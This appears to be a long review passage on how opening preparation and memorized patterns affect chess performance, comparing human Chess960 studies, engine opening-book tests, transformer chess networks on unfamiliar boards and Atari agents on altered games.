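In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) estimated how much preparation players bring to a game, which none of these experiments measures. They used the records of 76,562 games played in 2008 by players rated 1600 to 2399. With the program Fritz 12, which contains a large tree of opening theory, they found the first move in each game that was not in the tree. They assumed that the player who made this move knew the theory up to that point and no further. They counted this knowledge in ply, where one ply is a move by one side. If White leaves theory on the third move, White gets credit for knowing four ply.

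| Level | Average theory known, in ply | Moves memorized, if the opponent has 2 likely replies | Moves memorized, if the opponent has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class B | 14.3 | 889 | 10,930 |
| Class A | 15.6 | 2,297 | 32,800 |
| Candidate masters | 16.7 | 2,553 | 59,044 |
| Masters | 18.0 | 3,577 | 98,410 |

Masters left theory after nine moves by each side, less than two moves later than Class B players. But a small increase in depth requires much more memorization, because the number of possible lines grows at every turn. To estimate the total, Chassy and Gobet assumed that a player has prepared one answer to each of the opponent's likely moves, down to the average depth for that level. With three likely moves each time, a master playing White has one first move, three black replies to it, three answers to those, then nine replies, nine answers and so on. Over 18 ply this comes to

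1 + 2(3 + 3² + … + 3⁸) + 3⁹ = 39,364.

The same calculation for games as Black gives 59,046, for a total of 98,410. Chassy and Gobet's figure of about 100,000 memorized moves comes from this sum, which also counts the opponent's moves. The total depends heavily on the assumption of three likely replies. With two, it is 3,577, about 27 times smaller. Real preparation is also less regular, with many choices in the first moves and often only one later on. Players also study some lines much more deeply than others.

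The depths are less sensitive to such choices, but they do not measure memory alone, because a player can find a theoretical move by following general principles. Chassy and Gobet reply that a player who picked at random among plausible moves would reproduce a given 18-ply sequence only about 4 times in 100,000. However, the tree contains many sequences, and a game that follows any of them stays in theory. If sensible moves stayed inside the tree 90 percent of the time, a game between two players who had memorized nothing would follow theory for nine ply on average (0.9/0.1 = 9), half the depth recorded for masters.

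Other errors make the estimate too low. A player may know the theoretical move and deliberately choose a new one. Or the opponent may leave theory first, and then the game gives no evidence of how much more the player knew. The weaker player left theory first in 53 percent of these games.

Chassy and Gobet compare their figure of 100,000 opening moves with an estimate that masters know about 300,000 chunks. An opening move is useful in only one position, while a chunk is useful wherever the same group of pieces appears, including later in a Chess960 game.

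### Single positions and whole games

Laboratory experiments can identify causes, whereas a poor tournament result could have many explanations. When Bilalić and colleagues moved one bishop, every candidate master then found the mate, and the obvious explanation was the change in the position.

However, few of the participants were among the world's best. The grandmasters in the first and third Einstellung experiments had average ratings of about 2550. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) did include world-class players in *Intuition in chess*, in which 63 players, from candidate masters up, judged positions after a brief look. Differences in skill accounted for 44 percent of the variation in their errors. But the study compared simple positions with complex ones and balanced positions with unbalanced ones, not familiar positions with unfamiliar ones.

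Testing players on isolated positions also misses much of the benefit of preparation in a game. Players can steer towards openings they know, and recalling moves saves time for later decisions, as it did for Gukesh in Geneva. An experiment that gives every player five minutes for each position cannot measure that advantage. It also cannot show how an early mistake in an unfamiliar opening affects the next 30 moves.

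## What human games of Chess960 show

The laboratory experiments changed one position at a time, whereas in Chess960 both players play a whole game without their prepared openings. The evidence comes from amateurs on the website Lichess, who play thousands of Chess960 games a day, and from grandmasters who meet in a handful of Freestyle tournaments each year.

### The first move of a first game

*The Memory Premium* (Salant, Spenkuch and Almog, 2025) studied the first move that 147,357 Lichess players made in their first game of Chess960. Each player had White in a rated game and had already opened at least 20 standard games on the site. Most were amateurs, with a median rating of 1530 and a median of 276 previous standard games.

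The study counts a move as "in memory" if the player had opened at least one standard Lichess game with it. The average player had used four or five different first moves. A typical Chess960 start allows about 20, so players chose any given move 5.1 percent of the time on average.

Players chose their remembered moves 12.1 percentage points more often than the others, but much of this difference is unrelated to memory. Pushing the king's pawn two squares, for example, is popular in standard chess because it helps to control the centre, and it does the same from many Chess960 starts. Salant and colleagues therefore used the engine Stockfish to rate every first move from every start, and adjusted for each move's quality and general popularity. This reduced the difference, which they call the memory premium, to 3.8 points.

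The strictest comparison holds both the move and the starting position fixed. For example, it compares two players with similar ratings and equally many other moves in memory, one of whom has opened standard games by pushing the b-pawn one square while the other never has. Both face the same position, so the move is equally good for each of them and they have the same alternatives. Averaged over all moves, the player who has used a move before is 4.5 points more likely to choose it. Going from a very poor first move (the 5th percentile) to a very good one (the 95th) raises the choice rate by only 3.2 points.

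To check that the method alone does not produce such a premium, Salant and colleagues randomly swapped the players' histories a thousand times. The estimate from the real histories was more than 20 times as large as the largest estimate from the swapped histories.

| Group | Memory premium, in points | Average choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated half of players | 4.7 | 5.1% |
| Lower-rated half of players | 4.4 | 5.1% |
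| More experienced half of players | 3.2 | 5.1% |
| Less experienced half of players | 6.5 | 5.1% |
| Moves within 20 centipawns of the best | 6.4 | 9.4% |
| Worse moves | 3.6 | 3.4% |

Weaker players did not rely on familiar moves more than stronger players did, but players with fewer standard games relied on them twice as much as players with more. Part of that difference may come from the study's definition of a remembered move, which includes moves a player tried once and forgot. Someone with 2,000 games probably has several of those. Familiarity adds more percentage points to how often players choose good moves, but the proportional increase is larger for bad moves.

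### Memory or taste

The label "in memory" may reflect a player's taste as well as what the player remembers. Pushing the king's pawn two squares has the largest premium of any move, 34.7 points, yet anyone who has played 20 games of chess knows this move, if only from opponents. A player who has never used it in 20 or more games probably prefers other kinds of opening, and might turn it down in Chess960 for the same reason.

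A fixed taste would not easily explain some other findings. The premium was larger for moves the player had used recently, even among moves used equally often. It grew by about 0.3 points for each additional piece on its usual square. In a player's second Chess960 game, it was 3.9 points if the player had played standard chess between the two games and 2.7 points if not.

Salant and colleagues also tested directly for a causal effect. In 41,990 cases, someone who already played Chess960 used a particular first move in a standard game for the first time. If memory matters, that player should then choose the move more often in Chess960. The choice rate rose by about 0.3 percentage points immediately after. A difference-in-differences comparison with moves the player had still not used put the increase at 0.2 to 0.4 points.

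These estimates are less than a tenth of the main one, for two reasons. On average, the players were between their 16th and 17th games of Chess960 as White, when the premium had already fallen by about half. They had also used the moves only once, which leaves a weak memory, while players in the main analysis had used the remembered moves 111 times on average. When Salant and colleagues applied their original method to moves used only once, in the 16th and 17th games, they also got 0.4 points. The two methods therefore agree for weak memories, the only case where they can be compared, but it is still unclear how much of the 4.5 points comes from memory and how much from taste.

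A revised version of the paper adds a laboratory experiment, from which Salant and colleagues conclude that people use memory to choose which options to consider carefully. This would fit the behaviour of the opening specialists in the laboratory, who considered fewer moves in their own openings and followed them further.

### When familiar moves are good

The habit weakens with practice. Among 16,731 players who played White in at least 50 Chess960 games, the premium fell quickly and levelled off at about 2.5 points after about 25 games, which is still half the average choice rate. These players also formed new habits, since the premium was larger for moves they had used in earlier Chess960 games.

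Relying on familiar moves was usually sensible. A move's quality in standard chess accounts for less than 6 percent of the variation in its quality in Chess960. But the moves people use in standard chess tend to be useful in many settings, and Stockfish rated them better on average than other moves, however unusual the starting position. When Salant and colleagues compared cases in which the same player met the same starting position more than once, the familiar moves were usually the better ones.

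The starting positions that least resemble standard chess were the exception. In these, the best unfamiliar move tended to be better than the best familiar one, and players did better when they abandoned their habits. Salant said in Kellogg Insight's *New game, old moves* (2025) that the surprise is that "we keep using this heuristic even when the situation is ...".

Chess960 thus removes preparation, but players still use some pattern knowledge from the first move. In the strangest starting positions, this knowledge leads them to worse moves, as the smothered mate did in the laboratory.

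### Why newcomers lose

The newcomers lost 61 percent of their first games, won 36 percent and drew 3 percent, although they all had White. Counting a draw as half a win, they scored about 37 percent, which is what the Elo formula predicts against opponents rated 90 points higher.

The opponents must have had some advantage over the newcomers other than preparation. Both sides had lost their preparation, and an equal loss does not lower either side's score.

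The opponents' most likely advantage is practice, since many of them had presumably played Chess960 before and had got used to its odd castling. General strength doesn't explain the result, because the newcomers still scored below 50 percent after Salant and colleagues adjusted for both players' ratings in standard chess. Poor first moves can't explain much either. A first move that is 30 centipawns better raises White's chance of winning by only about one percentage point.

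Some newcomers may also have scored lower because they depended on preparation more than their opponents did. The results do not distinguish this from lack of practice, and they do not measure how much worse both players played than they would have in standard chess.

### The same names at the top

At the elite level, however, the usual argument is that preparation cannot matter much because the same people win both games. The first Freestyle rating list, published in June 2025, supports the premise that the same people win. It covered 578 players and had the same top three as the standard list, in the same order (TarjeiJS, 2025, *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings*). The table compares it with the standard ratings for February 2026 (*Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List*, 2026) and the Freestyle world championship held that month (Crowther, 2026,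 *FIDE Freestyle Chess World Championship 2026*).

| Player | Freestyle list, June 2025 | Standard list, February 2026 | Freestyle championship, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnus Carlsen | 1st (2909) | 1st (2840) | 1st |
| Hikaru Nakamura | 2nd (2818) | 2nd (2810) | did not play |
| Fabiano Caruana | 3rd (2804) | 3rd (2795) | 2nd |
| Vincent Keymer | 6th (2766) | 4th (2776) | 4th |
| Nodirbek Abdusattorov | 23rd (2702) | 12th (2751) | 3rd |

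Some of the agreement between the two lists may be built in. Carlsen started on the Freestyle list at 2830, close to his standard rating, which suggests that the organizers used standard ratings as the starting values. If so, the list would take a long time to move away from them. After each game, a player's rating changes by

K × (score − expected score),

and in standard chess FIDE sets K at 10 for top players. Suppose the Freestyle list does the same, and a player's starting rating is 100 points too high. Against opponents with the same rating, that player loses about 1.4 points per game at first, and after 20 games the rating is still about 75 points too high. The June 2025 list drew on only five events.

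Some players still ranked differently in the two games. Gukesh, the world champion in standard chess, was 26th in Freestyle with a rating of 2701, 21 places below his standard rank. Keymer, who had won the Freestyle event at Weissenhaus in February 2025, was sixth. These rankings are weak evidence that Gukesh depends on preparation more than his rivals and Keymer less. The player in 20th place had 2711, only ten points more than Gukesh, and with a K-factor of 10, Gukesh would have closed that gap by winning one game that he had lost. Keymer was fourth in the world in standard chess by February 2026, so his Freestyle results may have been an early sign that he was improving at both games.

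### Small fields and few games

FIDE and the company Freestyle Chess jointly organized the February 2026 championship, again at Weissenhaus. It was the first official world championship under the Freestyle name (FIDE, 2026). Eight players played each other once, with ten minutes each per game plus five seconds per move. The top four then played short knockout matches, with 25 minutes each per game plus ten seconds per move.

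With Nakamura absent, Carlsen, Caruana and Keymer had the three highest standard ratings in the field, and all three reached the last four. This would happen by chance one time in 14, because only 5 of the 70 possible groups of four include all three. The result is modest evidence that strength in standard chess carries over to Chess960.

The scores in the first stage are weaker evidence still. Carlsen had 4.5 points from seven games, the next three players had 4, and the rest had 3.5, 3, 3 and 2. If all eight players had been equally strong and the same number of games had been drawn, the standard deviation of their scores would typically have been about 1.1 points. It was actually 0.75. The scores were closer together than chance would usually make them, so they are no evidence that any of the eight was better than the others.

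Carlsen beat Caruana 2.5–1.5 in the final. He won the third game from what Behrend (2026) calls a "dead lost position" in *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship*. If Caruana had won that game, he would have led 2–1 with one game to play. Behrend also notes that Carlsen had tried and failed to win FIDE's earlier Fischer Random championship.

Results also vary a good deal from year to year. Carlsen won all nine of his games at the 2025 Freestyle open in Karlsruhe. A year later, Keymer and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave tied for first ahead of him, and Keymer won the title on tiebreak, according to FIDE's *Vincent Keymer wins Freestyle Chess Open*. The next month, Carlsen was still first on the standard rating list for May 2026 and Keymer was seventh, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026).

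At a festival in Biel in July 2026, the same grandmasters played both a Chess960 section and a triathlon of standard chess at three speeds. Matthias Bluebaum and Aydin Suleymanli tied for first in the Chess960 section with 4.5 points from seven games, according to ChessBase's *Biel Masters* (2026). ChessBase's *Aronian and Finek convincingly win 2026 Triathlons in Biel* (2026) reports that Levon Aronian won the triathlon, ahead of Suleymanli, Yagiz Kaan Erdogmus and Le Quang Liem. Bluebaum was not in the top four of the triathlon, and Aronian was not in the top three at Chess960. These differences may mean little, because only half a point separated first place from fifth in the Chess960 section, and one different result could have changed the order.

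The choice of players matters too, because if organizers invite only the elite of standard chess, one of them is certain to win. Karlsruhe is a better test because it is an open tournament, and its leaders were also among the world's best at standard chess. The 2027 championship should have a less restricted field than an invitation event, since some places will go to players from the Karlsruhe open and online competitions, according to ChessBase's *Qualification paths for the FIDE Freestyle Chess World Championship 2027*.

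Results from fast Chess960 games are also hard to interpret, because a player who does well in ten-minute games may be good without preparation or may just be good at playing fast. Aronian's win in Biel, for example, rested on his rapid and blitz results. A fair comparison would use standard games at the same speed, but the ratings in the table come from slow games.

It is fair to conclude that the strongest standard players are also very strong at Chess960. Preparation may still matter a lot, because rankings don't show any loss of strength that all the players share. Hindustan Times' *Shuffle the back rank, keep the score* (2026) reports that FIDE will introduce an official Chess960 rating. That will provide much longer records, but an Elo-type rating won't show a shared loss either.

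An engine can play without an opening book, so it could serve as an outside reference. In *Chess960 Superhumans!*, a commentator on a computer championship had the impression that engines are even further ahead of humans in Chess960 than in standard chess. Losing their opening preparation would put humans further behind. One could test this by comparing the same players' centipawn loss in both games, at the same speed, over the first ten moves and later. If lost preparation is the main cause, the difference between the two games should be largest in the opening. Salant and colleagues measured move quality only for White's first move.

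### Starting positions of unequal difficulty

Such a comparison would have to allow for the starting positions, some of which are much harder than others. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, estimated how hard it is to find the best moves from each of the 960. At every turn, he takes the difference Δ between the engine's scores for the best and second-best moves, in centipawns. He assumes that a strong player choosing between these two finds the better one with probability

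P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/10)).

The difficulty of the turn, in bits, is −log₂ P:

- If the two moves are equally good, P is 0.5 and the difficulty is 1 bit.
- If the best move is 10 centipawns better, P is 0.73 and the difficulty is 0.45 bits.
- If it is 30 centipawns better, P is 0.95 and the difficulty is 0.07 bits.

Barthelemy adds up the bits over the first ten moves by each side. The totals range from 2.6 to 17.2 bits and average 9.7. The players' chance of finding the better move at all 20 turns is about 1 in 6 in the easiest start and about 1 in 150,000 in the hardest. The standard start has 11.2 bits, a chance of about 1 in 2,400, and is harder than roughly 72 percent of the starts. By this measure, a player with no preparation would find the average Chess960 opening slightly easier than the standard one, so added difficulty would not explain a drop in performance.

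Human play gives the measure some support. In 1,000 Lichess games, players generally took longer over positions with higher totals. Opening positions were a partial exception. Players often moved quickly there even when the best moves were almost equally good, which Barthelemy attributes to memorized theory.

However, a turn can be difficult in this sense even when the wrong choice does little harm. If two moves are equally good, the turn counts as 1 bit, the maximum, but the player loses nothing by choosing either. The average loss under his model is Δ × (1 − P), which is zero for equal moves, 2.7 centipawns when the best move is 10 centipawns better, and 1.4 when it is 30 better. The model leaves out the third-best move and all worse ones, including all the serious blunders. Mistakes may therefore do little harm even from a starting position with a high total.

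A familiar start can also be difficult. The hardest start on Barthelemy's list is the standard one with the bishops and knights swapped. Its total is 6 bits higher than that of standard chess, although players' habits would seem to fit it better than most starts. Four of the eight pieces are on their usual squares, compared with about two in the average game that Salant and colleagues studied.

A tournament uses only a few of the 960 starts. The standard deviation of the totals is 2.4 bits, so the average over seven random starts typically differs from the overall average by about 0.9 bits (2.4/√7). That is more than half the difference between standard chess and the average start. Players might look more or less accurate at an event just because of which starts were selected.

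White's advantage also varies. Stockfish put White ahead in 959 of the 960 starts, by 33 centipawns on average, compared with 28 in standard chess. The evaluations quoted earlier, from another source, were 18 for Chess960 and 22 for standard chess, so which game appears to favour White more depends on the engine and its settings. The extreme evaluations are especially unreliable. The start that most favoured White scored 81 centipawns at a search depth of 30 ply, but only about 50 at 40 ply.

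These differences hardly matter for amateurs. At the rate Salant and colleagues found, raising White's advantage from 33 to 81 centipawns would increase White's chance of winning by less than two percentage points. Grandmasters are better at exploiting a small advantage. Barthelemy recommends balancing the colours or playing two games from each start, so that each player has White once.

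## Chess engines and game-playing networks under changed conditions

A chess engine without its opening book can serve as a reference for human players in Chess960 only if it plays nearly as well there as in standard chess. Networks that choose moves without searching have no separate book to remove, so they are a poor reference but interesting to test.

### What an opening book is worth

An opening book saves an engine time on the clock and gives it moves that people or other programs have checked at length. Testers can measure a book's value by playing an engine with the book against an identical copy without one. Kai Laskos and Guenther Simon report a series of such matches from about 2016 in *The scaling with time of opening books*. Most of the games were very fast, with a small time bonus for each move.

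| Engine with the book | Time per side | How the other copy opened | Games | Value of the book, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | 20 seconds | On its own | 400 | 62 |
| Komodo | 6 minutes | On its own | 80 | 80 |
| Stockfish | 20 seconds | On its own | 400 | 98 |
| Stockfish | 6 minutes | On its own | 140 | 133 |
| Stockfish | 20 seconds | With a few common moves | 400 | 111 |
| Stockfish | 6 minutes | With a few common moves | 160 | 37 |
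| Stockfish, small general book | 20 seconds | With a few common moves | 1,000 | 17 |
| Stockfish, large tuned book | 20 seconds | With a few common moves | 411 | 96 |

Saved time explains only part of this. Laskos estimated the saving at 15 to 20 percent of the engine's total time, and doubling the time was worth about 80 points at six minutes per side. An engine that saves 20 percent has 25 percent more time for each remaining move, which should be worth about 26 points (80 × log₂ 1.25). The rest presumably comes from better moves. Another contributor to the discussion, jdart, pointed out that a search only looks forward, while opening theory also draws on the results of earlier games.

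However, the largest values in the table are doubtful. Simon objected that a copy without a book may keep repeating the same opening, so the match tests only a few lines. When Laskos gave the copy without a book a few common moves to vary its openings, the book's value at six minutes fell from 133 points to 37.

Other estimates fall in the same range. Allgeuer found that books were probably worth no more than about 40 Elo points in older tests with the engine Crafty, while *How many Elo points is a book?* reports a gain of about 100 from a simple book with another engine. Older engines therefore lost some strength without their books, though the amount depended heavily on the engine and the book.

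In *A question about the value of books in closing gap between egnines*, jdart explains that the best engines can now regularly draw even from inferior positions, so they seldom lose because of a poor opening. When Uski, in *Stockfish 17.1*, played two recent versions of Stockfish against each other, 391 of the 400 games were draws. Even if one side had won all nine of the others, its advantage would have been only 8 rating points. At that draw rate, a match between copies of an engine with and without a book could hardly show any difference, though the book might still lead to better positions.

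An engine may also keep some opening knowledge after its book is deleted. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network called NNUE. In an early test of it, *Is this SF NN almost like 20 MB book?*, a version with the network and no book scored 59 percent over 100 games against a version with a book. The network made the engine stronger overall, so the score does not measure the value of a book. The version with the network also sometimes played 18 moves of theory. These could be opening knowledge stored in the network, but the engine may have found them by searching.

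### Engine ratings in Chess960

Rating lists cannot replace these matches. In April 2023, Stockfish was rated over 4000 on one organization's Chess960 list, more than 250 points above the best engine on the organization's main lists for standard chess, according to *Breaking the 4000 Barrier* (2023). The ratings differ because the lists are separate rating pools, not because Stockfish plays better without opening theory.

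The same organization's lists for September 2026 show this again. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in Chess960 and 3829 in Chess324, a milder shuffle that leaves the kings and rooks in place. But the gaps between engines are similar on both lists. Dragon 3.3 is 95 points behind Stockfish on each, and PlentyChess is 17 points behind on one and 20 on the other. These engines apparently cope about equally well with either shuffle, but the ratings would not reveal a loss of strength that they all shared.

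Tournament victories have the same limit. Stockfish won the league, cup, Swiss and Chess960 events of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in a single season, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Fischer Random Chess final to cap quadruple crown*. TCEC results are also hard to use as a measure of preparation because, even in standard chess, the organizers choose the opening positions and engines can't use their own books. An engine that does equally well in standard chess and Chess960 has shown that it can handle unusual positions, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing its book, because it played standard chess without one too.

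The opening also matters less to engines than one might expect. In *Low impact of opening phase in engine play?*, Laskos divided Stockfish's 272-point advantage over a weaker engine, Cheng, by phase of the game. The first 12 moves contributed 54 points and the next 12 contributed 90. Most of the advantage therefore came after the opening, the phase that Chess960 changes most.

### AlphaZero and retraining

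DeepMind's program AlphaZero combines search with a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself. In 2018 it beat Stockfish by 155 wins to 6 in a 1,000-game match. DeepMind (2018) also started matches from common human openings and from positions used at TCEC, and AlphaZero won every match. It also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book. The book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018).

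AlphaZero therefore did not depend on choosing its own openings. But these were still ordinary chess positions, and many may have come up when it played against itself.

In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind used AlphaZero to study alternative rules for chess. They trained a new network for each set of rules, so the study tests the learning procedure rather than any one trained network. If the new rules abolish castling, for example, a network trained on ordinary chess may still prepare to castle, and the drop in its performance would show how much it depends on that habit. A new network trained without castling never acquires the habit. If it plays well, the training method works for more than one game, but the result would not show how much the original network had memorized.

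The two tests also correspond to different human situations. A grandmaster who enters a Chess960 tournament brings everything learned from standard chess, including good and bad habits. Retraining is more like raising a new grandmaster who has only played the variant. By Chollet's measure of intelligence, the new network's skill would also have to be weighed against the number of games it needed, and one version of AlphaZero trained on 44 million.

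### Two networks without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play chess without searching. They took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the player's chance of winning after each legal move, which gave about 15 billion examples. The networks learned to predict these estimates. In a game, the program plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

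Their largest network, with 270 million adjustable numbers (parameters), reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. They tested Chess960 only with a smaller network of 9 million parameters, mostly against other programs. It was rated 2054 in standard blitz and 1539 in Chess960, a difference of 515 points. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player with the lower rating would score only about 5 points in 100 games against a player with the higher one.

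A year later, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár got what looks like the opposite result in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). They trained a 270-million-parameter network on nearly the same positions, but only to predict Stockfish's preferred move. Its Lichess ratings were 1550 in standard bullet chess and 1571 in Chess960. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it came third of six in standard chess and fifth of six in Chess960.

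| Network and measure | Standard chess | Chess960 | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters, Lichess rating | 2054 | 1539 | Mostly programs |
| Mészáros and colleagues, 270 million parameters, Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | Programs and people |
| Mészáros and colleagues, 270 million parameters, share of points | 61% | 36% | The same five Stockfish levels |

Lichess rates standard chess and Chess960 in separate pools, which could explain much of the disagreement. The two ratings aren't directly comparable, so neither the 515-point drop nor the 21-point gain accurately measures the change in playing strength. Even within standard blitz, Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2895 against people and 2299 against programs. The same network's rating thus differed by 596 points depending on its opponents, more than the small network's rating differed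 between standard chess and Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues also don't report the number of games or the margin of error for the Chess960 rating.

Mészáros and colleagues' Lichess ratings have a similar weakness. The network's opponents were people in 14 percent of its standard bullet games and 57 percent of its Chess960 games. Their average rating, counting all opponents, was 1572 in standard bullet and 2041 in Chess960. The network scored 30 percent in Chess960, winning 23 percent of its games and drawing 14 percent. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 30 percent against opponents rated 2041 is playing at about 1890, more than 300 points above the rating the network received. The opponents may have varied so much in strength that their average is misleading. In any case, a rating from 100 such games is too uncertain to show that the network lost no strength.

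Mészáros and colleagues suspect that their network seemed to do well at Chess960 on Lichess because its human opponents also lost the benefit of their preparation. Stockfish, by contrast, searches for a good move in both standard chess and Chess960.

The five Stockfish levels can therefore serve as reference players. The gap between the strongest and weakest levels was nearly the same in standard chess (458 points) and Chess960 (467 points). The network was 105 points stronger than their average in standard chess and 132 points weaker in Chess960, a loss of 237 points relative to Stockfish. This figure is the better estimate of what the network lost, because the opponents were the same in both games. It may be slightly low if Stockfish's evaluation also suits standard positions better.

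Memorized opening moves can explain little of that loss. Mészáros and colleagues started the standard games from published opening lines, and in Chess960 they had full-strength Stockfish play the first ten moves for both sides. In both games the network chose its first move after the opening, although it may have remembered some continuations from the published lines. Most of the 237 points must then reflect pattern knowledge that fits standard positions better, even after ten moves of development.

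The training method also makes it unlikely that the network memorized openings heavily. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from their data, so the network saw even the most common openings only a few times. They argue that memorization cannot explain its strength, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. This is a good argument that the network does not depend on stored moves, but it could still depend on patterns it learned from similar positions.

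Mészáros and colleagues' network pushed the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 72 percent of the 959 non-standard Chess960 starting positions, while Stockfish chose one of those moves in only 28 percent. Human newcomers to Chess960 rely on remembered moves in a similar way.

### Legal moves on impossible boards

A chess program usually receives a list of legal moves and chooses among them. Mészáros and colleagues gave their network no such list, so it could propose any move, legal or not. This let them test its playing strength separately from its knowledge of how the pieces move.

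The training data excluded all positions in which a player had more pieces of a kind than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Pawn promotion can produce such positions, but the network had never seen one. Other tests used extreme boards with 3 to 15 white knights, 2 to 4 white rooks and the two kings. The last test was Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them.

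| Test | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Single positions from ordinary games | 100% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% |
| Full games of standard chess | 99.9% |
| Full games of Chess960 | 99.4% |
| Full games of Horde | 96.0% |

A table of remembered positions could not produce these results. The network must have learned rules for moving each piece that also work on boards unlike any it trained on. In unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were with pieces that were shielding its own king from attack, a mistake it made in 4 of the 342 positions with such a piece.

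Small error rates add up over a game. If each move has a 99.36 percent chance of being legal, a player who makes 40 moves will make at least one illegal move in about 23 percent of games (1 − 0.9936⁴⁰). In standard chess, where each move has a 99.92 percent chance of being legal, the figure is about 3 percent.

The quality of the moves fell much more than their legality. On the boards with many knights and rooks, the network chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 2 percent of the time. That match rate is a poor measure of how well it played, because a side with fifteen knights and four rooks against a lone king may have dozens of winning moves. Chess960 starts have the same problem to a lesser degree. The network matched Stockfish's top-ranked move in 23 percent of them, but its move was among Stockfish's top five in 66 percent.

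The Horde results are clearer because the games had winners. The network came last, behind all five levels of a Stockfish version adapted to the variant. According to the table of results, it won 76 of its 500 games, 31 as White and 45 as Black. The paper's text lists all 76 as Black wins, which does not fit the total. The network could win some games as Black because capturing pieces is useful in ordinary chess too. It had learned the moves well enough to play an unfamiliar game legally, but it had no good way to work out how to achieve the new goal.

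### Searching a network for chess concepts

Another way to study the effect of Chess960 is to examine a network's internal activity. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) searched Ruoss and colleagues' largest network for six concepts from chess teaching, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away).

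Lomasov and colleagues used probes, which are small programs trained to detect from a network's internal numbers whether a position contains a given concept. If a probe succeeds, those numbers contain information about the concept, though the network may not use it to choose a move. They trained the probes on labelled standard positions, then tested them on other standard positions and on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled.

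With the most accurate type of probe, recognition of knight outposts fell from 84 to 72 percent, and recognition of central control fell from 77 to 73 percent. The average fall across the six concepts was 8 percentage points. The abstract reports a drop of 10 to 20 percent across all methods, but the drops in the detailed results range from about 1.5 to 11.7 points.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns instead of abstract understanding. The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion, because the positions also differed from those the probe was trained on. A probe trained on standard chess may learn, for example, to associate outposts with a certain pawn arrangement. It would then do worse in Chess960 even if the network represented outposts in the same way.

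Training new probes on Chess960 positions did not restore the accuracy, although it should have removed this problem. For knight outposts, the new probes reached 72 percent, the same as the old ones. The network may represent the concept less clearly in Chess960. The low accuracy could also be because the new probes had only 240 positions for training and testing, or because those positions were harder to label. Training probes on equally small sets from both games would make the comparison fairer.

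The study also assumes that this network plays Chess960 badly, although Ruoss and colleagues had tested this only with their much smaller network. The probes still recover a good deal of information about human concepts when the starting position changes, but they cannot measure how much playing strength depends on that information.

### Making the game easier

All these chess experiments are open to the objection that the variant was simply harder. Researchers working with Atari video games answered this objection by making the games easier.

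In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions increase the score. The researchers changed Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. This let them stop the traffic in a road-crossing game, remove enemies or recolour objects without changing anything else.

The clearest case is Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can do well by watching that paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues made the computer's paddle stand still after each of its shots. This should make it easier to score against, but the paddle's position no longer shows where the ball is. The agents in the table trained with PPO, a common method, and at least three people played each game.

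| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, changed game | Agent trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent pauses | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
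| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

The third column of scores separates the trained agent from the learning procedure, as with AlphaZero. In Pong, an agent trained on the changed game scored 18.1, so the method could learn that game. The original agent's score of −12.6 was therefore a result of its earlier training. It had learned a general pattern rather than a fixed sequence of moves, and that pattern worked in every game it had played but failed as soon as the opponent behaved differently.

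A drop in performance on a variant is easier to interpret when the variant is simpler than the original game. The drop combines the effects of lost exposure, added difficulty and the need to adapt. In a harder variant, the added difficulty may account for the whole drop. An easier variant should raise the score, so the other two causes must together account for more than the observed drop. If a player falls from 80 to 60 percent on a variant that is 10 points easier, for example, those two causes account for 30 points. The drop is therefore a minimum estimate of their combined effect, even if the tester doesn't know exactly how much easier the variant is.

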